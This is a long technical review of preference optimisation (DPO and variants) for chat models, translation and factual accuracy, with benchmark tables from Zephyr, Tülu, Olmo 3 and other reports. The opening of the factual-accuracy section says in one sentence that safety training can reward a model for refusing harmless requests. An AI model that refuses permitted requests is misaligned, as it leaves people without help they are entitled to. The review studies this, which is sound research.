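*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small team could build a good chat model without human labels. The team started from the base model Mistral 7B. For SFT they used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on all of them made capitalisation errors and told users that it had no personal experiences, even when they asked how to clean a car, so the team filtered the set down to about 200,000 conversations.

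"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" applied DPO to the 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback. The chosen response was the one GPT-4 had scored highest, and the rejected response was picked at random from the other three. Picking at random, rather than always using the worst response, was meant to give more variety and harder comparisons. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

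Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of its comparisons and the Llama model won 92.7%. Zephyr was much worse than proprietary models at mathematics and coding. Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in several ways to find out which steps mattered.

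| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO (Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Without SFT, the model never learned the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. Training the SFT model to imitate UltraFeedback's best responses made it worse, so the benefit of DPO did not come simply from seeing better answers. One epoch of DPO (one pass through the data) produced a large gain on MT-Bench but raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2, although Tunstall and colleagues describe both gains as large. A clear gain on AlpacaEval appears only in the final model, after three epochs.

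After the first epoch of DPO training, the model already ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, which is normally a sign of overfitting, yet its chat scores continued to improve with further epochs. One likely reason is that widening the margin between preferred and rejected responses still lowers the loss, so the model keeps changing. However, longer DPO training made the model worse when SFT had run for more than one epoch.

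*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023) applied Zephyr's recipe and settings to the Tülu 2 models, which build on Llama 2 and have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. DPO was stable even at 70B, which had not been obvious in advance. It raised the 70B model's AlpacaEval win rate from 86.6% to 95.1% and its MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89. MMLU barely changed (67.3 to 67.8), and GSM8K fell slightly, from 73.0 to 71.5. The 7B model's results show the risk of relying on one chat benchmark, since its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 11 points while its MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 6.30 to 6.27, even though GPT-4 judged both benchmarks.

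The 70B model's score on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, also fell by a third, from 53.6 to 35.8. This lowered its average over seven benchmarks from 73.8 to 72.1 despite the AlpacaEval gain. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to the mostly English training data. They may be right, but the scoring method could also have contributed, because it measures word overlap with a reference answer and can penalise a correct answer for being too long. DPO lengthened AlpacaEval answers by 15% at 7B, 37% at 13B and 40% at 70B, and the TyDi QA losses also grew with model size, from 1.9 to 13.5 to 17.8 points.

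They also found that UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and excluded it from their comparisons. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, so its TruthfulQA score, the highest among the 7B models in its comparison, may be inflated.

### Repeated rounds and fresh responses

Zephyr and Tülu 2 each went through one round of DPO, on responses written by other models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared responses from Meta's latest models, and Meta trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to pick the best of several sampled responses for SFT. Meta then ran DPO mainly on the newest comparisons, with an extra loss term to keep the chosen responses probable. Collecting new comparisons each round kept the pairs close to what the current model would write.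 Meta also tried PPO and reported that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, but did not publish figures for the comparison.

Other developers automated the same idea. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes a first stage of DPO on a fixed dataset, then two more rounds in which the newest model writes 16 responses to each prompt and a reward model selects a pair from them.

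In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding a model's own responses to its preference data helps. They kept the prompts the same and compared pairs written entirely by other models with pairs in which one response always came from the 8B SFT model they were about to train. Including the model's own responses improved its average benchmark score. They also tried a mixture of both kinds of pair, and used both kinds in the final data. They too compared DPO with PPO. Without much tuning, PPO performed slightly worse than DPO, and it took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one.

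### Choosing prompts and pairs

Tülu 3 is also the most useful public record of how the choice of prompts affects a chat model. Performance improved when Lambert and colleagues added distinct prompts, but not when they added more preference pairs for the same prompts. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining its four responses per prompt left the average score about the same and slightly worsened results on AlpacaEval and GSM8K. Prompts not used in SFT worked a little better than reused ones, although the best mixture contained both.

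*Tülu 3: Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* reports mixed success in targeting particular skills. For precise instruction-following, the researchers asked GPT-4o to relax one constraint in a prompt, so that a response to the new version would break a rule in the original. Using these responses as the rejected ones raised IFEval scores. Similar sets for mathematics and code failed to improve either subject and slightly lowered the overall average. The average scores of the listed prompt mixtures differ by less than two points, so tuning the mixture has a fairly modest effect. The best mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B. The researchers suspect that the gap is wider at 70B because many of UltraFeedback's responses come from models weaker than the one they were training.

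The developers of Olmo 3 Instruct (December 2025), the non-reasoning chat model in the Olmo 3 family, paid more attention to the contrast within each pair. They combined delta pairs with judged ones. After their first attempt at judged pairs failed, they made sure that every prompt had some responses from weak models, and they used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, the option Tunstall and colleagues had turned down. *Olmo 3* reports that these changes raised the average on nine benchmarks from 55.4 to 57.4. The SFT model they started from scored 51.9, delta pairs alone gave 57.6, and the two sources together gave 60.4.

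The combination is probably still the best choice, but the last figure may overstate its advantage, most of which comes from a single benchmark. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the combined data scored 66.9, while neither source alone scored above 53.6. On the other eight benchmarks, the combination beat the delta pairs by an average of only 1.0 point and the judged pairs by 1.6.

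The remaining 10,000 or so pairs are longer conversations. The developers extended existing prompts either by having a model write follow-up requests or by placing related questions and answers before the original question. The two conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply, so the label can only refer to that reply.

The developers also had to limit differences in response length. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen response was more than about 500 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the delta pairs were similar. For general chat and the longer conversations, they kept only pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered the model's mathematics scores somewhat, but staff who tried it almost always preferred the shorter answers. Later reinforcement learning also progressed more steadily and ended with better results when it started from the concise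 model.

### Before and after DPO in Olmo 3 Instruct

The table shows scores for the SFT model and for the same model after DPO, before any reinforcement learning. The larger model belongs to an updated release, Olmo 3.1.

| Benchmark | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.8 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 69.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
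| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 28.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 47.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 74.4 | 86.6 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 23.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 69.0 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
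| Safety (average) | 89.5 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 |

These gains are much broader than those of Tülu 2, and the improvement in mathematics and reasoning is especially striking. The SFT model was unusually well prepared for this improvement because the developers had started from a checkpoint of their reasoning model and trained it on new data with the visible reasoning removed. Longer answers probably helped too. *Olmo 3* reports that scores on MATH and AIME increase with response length, and the 100-token limit did not apply to the mathematics pairs. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better mathematics and how much from writing out more steps.

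Choosing how long to train was also difficult. As the developers added delta pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while scores on AIME 2024 were still improving at that point. This resembles the overshooting in the experiment with bold headings, although here it began sooner for some skills than for others. The developers tuned the size of the dataset along with the learning rate, and picked the checkpoint with the best balance. Increasing the share of prompts in one subject did not always improve performance in that subject. Adding code prompts, for instance, lowered the code scores.

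### Model reports from 2026

In 2026 some developers kept the DPO loss but replaced the fixed dataset with responses that the current model writes throughout training. In this method, called online DPO, a judge or reward model ranks the responses, and the model learns from each pair straight away. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Mistral's small models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The model writes two responses, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The loss uses these probabilities as weights, so a near tie no longer counts as a clear win. Any response that repeats itself endlessly loses automatically. A fixed dataset from other models would rarely contain this fault, and Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues consider online training particularly important for removing it. They found that people preferred the results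 to those of both SFT and ordinary DPO.

They also use online DPO on their reasoning models, this time after GRPO. Reasoning models are often poor at conversation, and the extra stage substantially improved chat scores at 8B and 14B. The reward model receives only the final answer, not the reasoning.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open models from Switzerland, also applies DPO after reinforcement learning. Its developers tested several routes from the same 8B SFT model, which scored 80.2 on IFEval. Ordinary DPO left the score nearly unchanged at 80.0, online DPO raised it to 86.1, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks raised it to 85.8. Reinforcement learning followed by online DPO reached 89.6. Online DPO alone did as well as reinforcement learning alone, even though its judge scored only how helpful each response was and did not run the automatic checks.

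At 70B, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers, so the developers ran ordinary DPO first. Reinforcement learning had cut this model's average chat response from 367 tokens to 253, and ordinary DPO raised it to 495. Online DPO chooses among the model's own answers, so it can't favour longer ones if the model writes only short ones. This may be why the model needed outside examples first.

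Some developers skip the DPO stage. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, reinforcement learning starts directly from the SFT checkpoint.

### Chat scores and knowledge scores

The next table gives the change in points from the checkpoint just before DPO to the one just after. For Apertus 1.5, the starting point is the model after reinforcement learning. The AlpacaEval figures come from different versions and judges, so they are not comparable across rows.

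| Model | AlpacaEval | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 70B | +8.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 (GSM8K) |
| Tülu 3 405B | +19.4 | +2.2 | −3.5 (MATH) |
| Olmo 3 7B | +21.5 | +2.0 | +14.5 (MATH) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | +27.5 | +2.9 | +12.2 (MATH) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | +12.1 | +4.1 | +4.9 (MATH) |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | +33.5 | +5.2 | +7.0 (MATH) |

AlpacaEval scores rise several times as much as MMLU scores in every row, which can distort an average. For example, DPO raised the Tülu 3 405B model's average over nine benchmarks, excluding safety, from 76.3 to 79.0. AlpacaEval accounts for about four fifths of that gain, and the other eight benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points on average.

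A model can make the smaller gains on MMLU without learning new facts. In many current evaluations, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a program extracts the answer. A model that stays on topic and finishes clearly will score higher with the same knowledge. The 70B Apertus model produced degenerate output 10.6% of the time before DPO and 3.3% afterwards, which could account for part of its improvement. It had also lost 3.1 points on MMLU during reinforcement learning, so more than half of its 5.2-point gain from DPO made up for that loss.

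The Apertus developers set aside six benchmarks that they did not look at while choosing between checkpoints. DPO raised the 70B model's average score by 5.9 points on the main benchmarks but by only 0.7 on these six. For the 8B model, the gains were 5.5 and 2.4 points. The smaller gains on the six may reflect some overfitting to the main benchmarks, but the six also cover only knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and the 70B model had improved most in chat.

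### Judges related to the labeller

GPT-4 labelled Zephyr's training pairs and also judged Zephyr's answers on both chat benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models trained on its output and towards long answers that may be wrong.

The available evidence suggests that using the same model as labeller and judge adds little to the score by itself. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. Labels from GPT-4 Turbo, the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2, led to a score of 20.6 on that benchmark, while labels from Llama 3.1 405B led to 21.5. The test was small, and the labellers probably agreed on most pairs. In *Apertus 1.5*, Qwen models labelled all the pairs and GPT-4.1 judged the chat benchmarks, and the 70B model still gained 33.5 points on AlpacaEval. The UltraFeedback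 win rates also support this, since they were lower when the judge was GPT-4, which had supplied the labels, than when it was Claude 3 Sonnet.

A larger risk is that AI judges from different companies share the same biases, which a second company's judge could not correct. One such bias may be a preference for longer responses, since the Apertus model's chat responses nearly doubled in length while its score rose. Length-controlled scores help with this one bias. The choice of judge also affects the score. The released 70B model scored 59.4 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 67.2 in a separate evaluation with Llama 3.3 70B, although other settings may have differed.

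Human raters remain the best check, and they do not always agree with benchmarks. In *Ministral 3*, online DPO did not significantly improve the 3B reasoning model's results on public chat benchmarks, but the model trained with it did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, and the company released that version.

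## Summarisation and translation

Most test sets for summarisation and translation include human-written references that researchers can compare with a model's output. Rafailov and colleagues used summaries in their first tests of DPO in 2023, and other researchers applied the method to translation later that year. In translation, researchers often use automatic metrics both to choose the preference pairs and to score the trained model. This makes the pairs easy to produce but the reported gains harder to trust.

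### The first DPO experiments

In the simplest of the three original experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, and its score also served as the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. In 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO gained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. The two methods share an objective, so the difference must come from how well each optimises it.

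"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on summarisation using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, after SFT on summaries of Reddit posts. The preference pairs came from an earlier project in which people had compared summaries by a similar model. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. At high temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Further SFT on the preferred summaries hardly improved the win rate.

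A four-point lead is small compared with the effect of the judge's instructions. In a separate test, GPT-4 and human raters compared several models' summaries with those of PPO at temperature 0. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 judged which summary covered the important information better, and with the concise prompt it also judged which was more concise. The table shows how often each judge preferred the listed model to PPO.

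| Model | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

Changing the prompt was enough to reverse GPT-4's preference between DPO and PPO. People preferred DPO in 58% of 272 responses, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so DPO's lead is probably real but may be small. GPT-4 also gave the SFT model a much lower win rate than people did. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones.

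Both models also summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. At temperature 0, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 0.36 and PPO's was 0.26. DPO kept its lead on unfamiliar text, but both models lost most comparisons with the references.

The dialogue experiment gives weaker evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses that a person had compared. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses in the test set. For PPO, they relied on a publicly available model, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat even the original Pythia 2.8B. As a substitute, they sampled 128 responses from a fine-tuned model and used a reward model to pick the best, and DPO did as well or better. This substitute does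 not show how a well-tuned PPO run would perform, so the comparison in dialogue was left to later studies.

### Translation pairs from minimum Bayes risk decoding

Older translation metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference. Newer ones, such as BLEURT and COMET, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Some of these, including CometKiwi, need only the source sentence and the translation. Any of these metrics, old or new, can rank several translations of the same sentence to produce preference pairs.

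Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, obtain a ranking without any human reference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples a set H of translations from the model and gives each translation y the score

S(y) = (1/|H|) · Σ u(y′, y), summed over all y′ in H

where |H| is the number of translations and u is a metric, here BLEURT, that treats y′ as the reference. The highest score goes to the translation that agrees best with the others. A mistake that appears in only one sample therefore counts against it, but a mistake that the model makes every time does not. MBR decoding often improves translations, but with 32 samples it needs about a thousand metric comparisons per sentence. Yang and colleagues did this work once, on a training set, and then used DPO to teach the model the same ranking.

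Pairing the best translation with the worst worked about as well as adding the middle one to make two pairs. Pairing each translation with the next one in the ranking produced far more pairs but worse results. With 32 samples, this method scored 60.4 BLEURT on Chinese-to-English news, compared with 63.9 for pairing only the best and worst. Neighbours in the ranking often barely differ, so their order is probably mostly noise.

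The main experiments used BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-mt, two multilingual models with 7.1 billion parameters. On the same news test, BLOOMZ-mt scored 60.3 on BLEURT with ordinary decoding and 63.4 with MBR decoding over 32 samples. After DPO, it scored 63.9 with ordinary decoding, and its COMET score rose from 77.0 to 78.7. But DPO could not improve on a poor ranking. For a version of the model that had already gone through SFT, MBR decoding helped little or not at all in French, and DPO lowered the French-to-English COMET score from 86.6 to 83.4.

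The results also depended heavily on β, as a series of runs on the Chinese-to-English task shows.

| β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

Yang and colleagues ranked the training pairs with BLEURT, which was the only metric that rose at low values of β. The models trained with those values tended to repeat themselves, which BLEU and COMET penalise heavily. A developer who looked only at BLEURT would have chosen β = 0.3 and lost 3.5 points on COMET. Yang and colleagues chose 0.7 for most of their main results, well above the original default of 0.1. They did not use human raters, but cited earlier work in which people preferred the output of MBR decoding with BLEURT.

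### Contrastive Preference Optimisation

Translation models usually learn by imitating human references. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, argue that this limits a model to the quality of those references, which is sometimes poor. They scored translations in the FLORES-200 dataset with KIWI-XXL, a large version of CometKiwi. GPT-4's translations into English scored higher than the reference 79% of the time, and those of ALMA-13B, an open translation model built on Llama 2, did so 73% of the time. With another metric, XCOMET, the figures were 54% for GPT-4 and 60% for ALMA-13B. For translation out of English, the references scored higher on average.

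The results for translation into English are weaker evidence against the references than they appear. FLORES-200 consists of English text and its translations into other languages, so the English "references" are the originals. Xu and colleagues give one of these originals, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", as an example of a flawed reference. They fault it for not spelling out the name of Haiti's electoral council, which both models did when they translated the Chinese version back into English.

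*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) gives better evidence for the same point. At WMT, an annual machine translation competition, annotators mark errors in both the human references and the competing systems' output. The references ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three pairs in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the year and language pair.

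Xu and colleagues therefore used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET to score the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's translation for each of about 20,000 source sentences. The translation with the highest average score became the chosen response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. Many of the rejected translations were good. When the researchers instead made rejected translations by randomly deleting and swapping words in the chosen ones, most of the improvement in translation from English disappeared. Such random edits teach a model to avoid errors that it rarely makes.

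They also changed the loss. Contrastive Preference Optimisation (CPO) minimises

L = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_c|x) − β log π_θ(y_r|x) ) − log π_θ(y_c|x)

The term with σ is the DPO loss with a reference model that gives every translation the same probability, which makes the reference terms cancel. The last term is the SFT loss on the chosen translation, and it counteracts any fall in that translation's probability. Training without a reference model takes less memory and time, although DPO can get much of the same saving by using stored reference log-probabilities. Unlike DPO's margin, CPO's is positive only when the model gives the chosen translation a higher probability than the rejected one.

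Xu and colleagues prove that CPO's new preference term is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss. The proof assumes a reference model that perfectly matches the distribution of preferred translations. No developer has such a model, so the evidence for CPO is mainly experimental.

The researchers produced ALMA-R by training ALMA-13B with CPO, updating only 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size. The table gives average scores for translation from English into German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian.

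| Model | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B | 82.7 | 92.8 | 87.0 | 31.9 |
| ALMA-13B, SFT on chosen translations | 82.4 | 92.5 | 87.1 | 30.9 |
| ALMA-13B, DPO | 82.1 | 92.3 | 86.8 | 30.9 |
| ALMA-13B, CPO (ALMA-R) | 85.7 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4 | 83.8 | 93.2 | 87.7 | 33.2 |
| WMT winners | 84.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 39.0 |

ALMA-R beat GPT-4 and the competition winners on the two metrics used to choose the preference pairs, while ordinary DPO made the model slightly worse. Adding the SFT term to the DPO loss improved its results significantly, so the lack of that term explains at least part of DPO's poor performance. For translation into English, CPO raised the average XCOMET score from 86.7 to 89.1, but SFT on the chosen translations alone reached 88.4.

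### Near-equal pairs

Developers usually discard pairs of nearly equal quality. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, keep them by replacing the Bradley–Terry model, which has no ties and so forces DPO to treat every near tie as a win. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, adds a threshold α. If d is the reward margin between two responses, the probability that the first one wins is σ(d − α), the probability that the second one wins is σ(−d − α), and the rest goes to a tie:

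P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

Chen and colleagues set α = log 3, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. Training still increases the margin for pairs with a clear winner, but moves it towards zero for pairs labelled as ties. The researchers also tested the Davidson model, which assigns the probability of a tie differently, and got similar results.

For translation, the researchers sampled 32 outputs per sentence from BLOOMZ-mt. They treated the best and worst by BLEURT score as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie. Adding the ties to the training data made plain DPO do worse than it did on the clear pairs alone. With the ties included, the two new losses did about as well as DPO on clear pairs, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. Experiments with Reddit summaries showed the same pattern.

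The new losses also made the implicit rewards better at recognising near ties. On unseen translation pairs, with β = 0.1 and the Rao–Kupper rule, a model trained by DPO on clear pairs identified 33% of the ties, and one trained with the new loss identified 72%. However, accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%, and none of the ties came from human judgements. The translation ties were chosen using BLEURT, which was also used to score the results, and the summary ties were the pairs with the smallest margins under an earlier DPO model. Pairs that annotators had labelled as ties would make a better test.

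### Gaming the metrics

When a translation model is scored with the metric that chose its training pairs, a higher score could come from better translation or from exploiting the metric's mistakes. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* that switching to a related metric does not solve this problem. They had the translation model Tower-v2 7B write 20 Chinese versions of each English sentence and used MBR decoding with COMET to pick one. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, and scores on three other neural metrics, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, also improved, but chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Neural metrics are trained on similar data, so they can share the same errors. Comparison with human scores showed a similar distortion in COMET.

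Pombal and colleagues expect preference optimisation to cause less distortion than picking outputs directly, but they did not test this. ALMA-R's results are consistent with such distortion, as its neural scores rose while its BLEU score fell by almost five points. The drop alone doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation may share few words with the reference, especially if the reference is flawed.

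Xu and colleagues offered several replies to this objection. When they used only KIWI-XXL or only XCOMET to choose the pairs, scores on both metrics rose about as much as when they used the two together. ALMA-R, trained on pairs chosen using both metrics, also improved significantly on BLEURT. This is weak support because the metrics are related. They also argue that if metric bias could explain the gains, DPO and SFT on the same data should have benefited too. But a method that fits the pairs poorly may fail to exploit a metric for the same reason it fails to improve the translations.

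The human evaluation is more convincing. Four bilingual raters scored 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6 without knowing which model wrote each one. ALMA-13B averaged 4.86 and ALMA-R averaged 5.16. ALMA-R's translation was better in 37.5% of cases and worse in 22.2%, with ties in the rest. This is good evidence that ALMA-R translates better into English, but the raters did not assess translation out of English, where the metrics disagree most.

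Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, repeated the CPO training with XCOMET and found that its effect on chrF depended on the direction of translation. Into English, chrF rose from 58.5 to 59.8. Out of English, it fell from 49.5 to 47.7, although SFT on the same chosen translations raised it to 50.3. The human references among the candidates seem to have caused the fall, since chrF rose to 50.7 when the researchers left them out. Leaving them out also removed about two thirds of the gain on CometKiwi, which suggests that much of that gain had come from whatever distinguishes the references from model output.

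Candidates from the model itself worked almost as well as the mixed pool. With 50 samples per sentence and carefully selected pairs, they gave an XCOMET score of 92.9 for translation out of English, compared with 92.8 for the mixed pool, and chrF was only 0.4 points lower. Results were best when the chosen translation was the highest-quality one available and the rejected one was about 10% below the model's usual score. Rejected translations that were much worse, or almost as good as the chosen ones, helped less. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also relied on automatic metrics alone.

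The gains therefore seem real, although the objection seems right about their size. Developers can reduce the risk by sampling candidates from their own model, trying higher values of β and checking a word-overlap metric alongside the neural ones. Human raters are still necessary because metrics can also be biased towards a particular style. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One? (2025)* reports that a large CometKiwi model favours adequacy (keeping the meaning) over fluency. Training on pairs it selects could make a model's translations complete but stiff.

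### Recent translation systems

Researchers were still using DPO and its variants for translation in 2025, and much of the effort went into choosing preference pairs. *CRPO (2025)* applies ordinary DPO to ALMA-7B, using pairs selected by a measure that combines reward and model confidence. Its evaluation adds two metrics that were not used for selection, COMET-22 and an older CometKiwi, but both belong to the same family as the selection metrics. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2025) also applies preference training to translation.

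Other developers use reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high performing translation models* describes Tencent's 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan models, which went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning. They outperformed the Tower Plus models, which have up to 72 billion parameters, by 10% to 58% on benchmarks. The two families differ in too many ways for this result to show which training method is better.

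WMT results rank whole systems, so they also cannot show how much a DPO stage contributed, even when people judge the translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, and professional annotators assessed the output for half of the 30 language pairs. The organisers had first published an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), warning that it might favour systems that use MBR decoding or quality metrics to choose among their own outputs. Human judgement reduces that bias.

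As translations improve, good preference labels also become harder to get. Kim and colleagues inserted errors into human references and tested eight common metrics. None reliably detected a wrong name, and such errors changed which system ranked higher in up to 8 of the 36 pairs compared. Developers who build preference pairs from reference-based metrics may need a separate check for names, or human labels for sentences that contain names.

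## Factual accuracy and safe refusals

A translation metric can compare each candidate translation with the source sentence. A request for a biography or medical advice has no source text to compare against, so developers who want fewer false statements need another way to rank responses. General preference labels are a poor substitute because people and AI judges often reward fluent, confident answers. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) warn that training with DPO on such labels can reinforce hallucinations, here meaning statements that the facts do not support.

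Some researchers have therefore built preference pairs for factual accuracy, and others have built them for safety. Both kinds of training work, but they can also reward a model for stating fewer facts or refusing harmless requests.

### Ranking answers by their claims

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used DPO to reduce errors in short biographies and medical answers without human labels. Human fact-checking was too expensive. In earlier work that the paper cites, professionals took about nine minutes to check each biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000.

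They first sampled ten biographies of each person and six answers to each medical question from Llama 1 7B, Meta's early open model. GPT-3.5 then split every response into atomic claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". They tried two ways of scoring these claims.

The first way to score a response is to check its claims against a reference text. FactScore, an existing tool, looks up the relevant Wikipedia article, and a small model trained for fact-checking determines whether the article supports each claim. The score is the share of claims the article supports. This works only where a good reference exists.

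The second way to score a claim uses the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question ("What year was Yo-Yo Ma born?"), Llama 1 answers it 20 times, and a program groups matching answers. If the groups hold shares p₁, p₂, … of the answers, the claim's score is either the largest share or the expected confidence, Σ pᵢ². When 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the first measure gives 0.7 and the second gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The question has to be precise, because a vague one such as "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could split the answers between the cello and basketball, lowering the score even if the model knows his instrument.

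Neither confidence measure depends on which answer the response gave. A biography that gives the year as 1953 gets the same score for that claim as one that gives 1955. The method therefore rewards a response for covering topics on which the model is consistent and penalises it for covering others. It also cannot detect a misconception that the model repeats every time.

Finally, the researchers averaged the claim scores for each response and paired every response with every other response to the same prompt, marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. Ten responses give 45 pairs, so a final training set covering 288 people could contain up to 12,960 pairs. The researchers used all the responses for SFT and the pairs for DPO.

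### More accurate or less informative

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests for the conference version of the paper, with 125 people and 100 medical conditions that did not appear in training. They used FactScore to count the correct and incorrect facts per response. In the table, the confidence method uses the largest share of answers.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Error rate | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong | Error rate |
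|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 30% | 10.0 | 6.9 | 40% |
| Llama 1, DPO with Wikipedia | 14.5 | 3.7 | 19% | 12.6 | 4.2 | 25% |
| Llama 1, DPO with confidence | 9.7 | 2.4 | 18% | 11.5 | 5.6 | 33% |
| Llama 2, SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 31% | 10.7 | 6.2 | 37% |
| Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 21.4 | 6.3 | 23% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 38% |
| Llama 2, DPO with Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 12% | 13.3 | 3.0 | 19% |
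| Llama 2, DPO with confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 22% | 12.9 | 5.3 | 29% |

Compared with Llama 2 Chat, the Wikipedia method halved the error rate on medical questions and cut it by 47% on biographies (the table gives 47%, but the abstract gives 53%).

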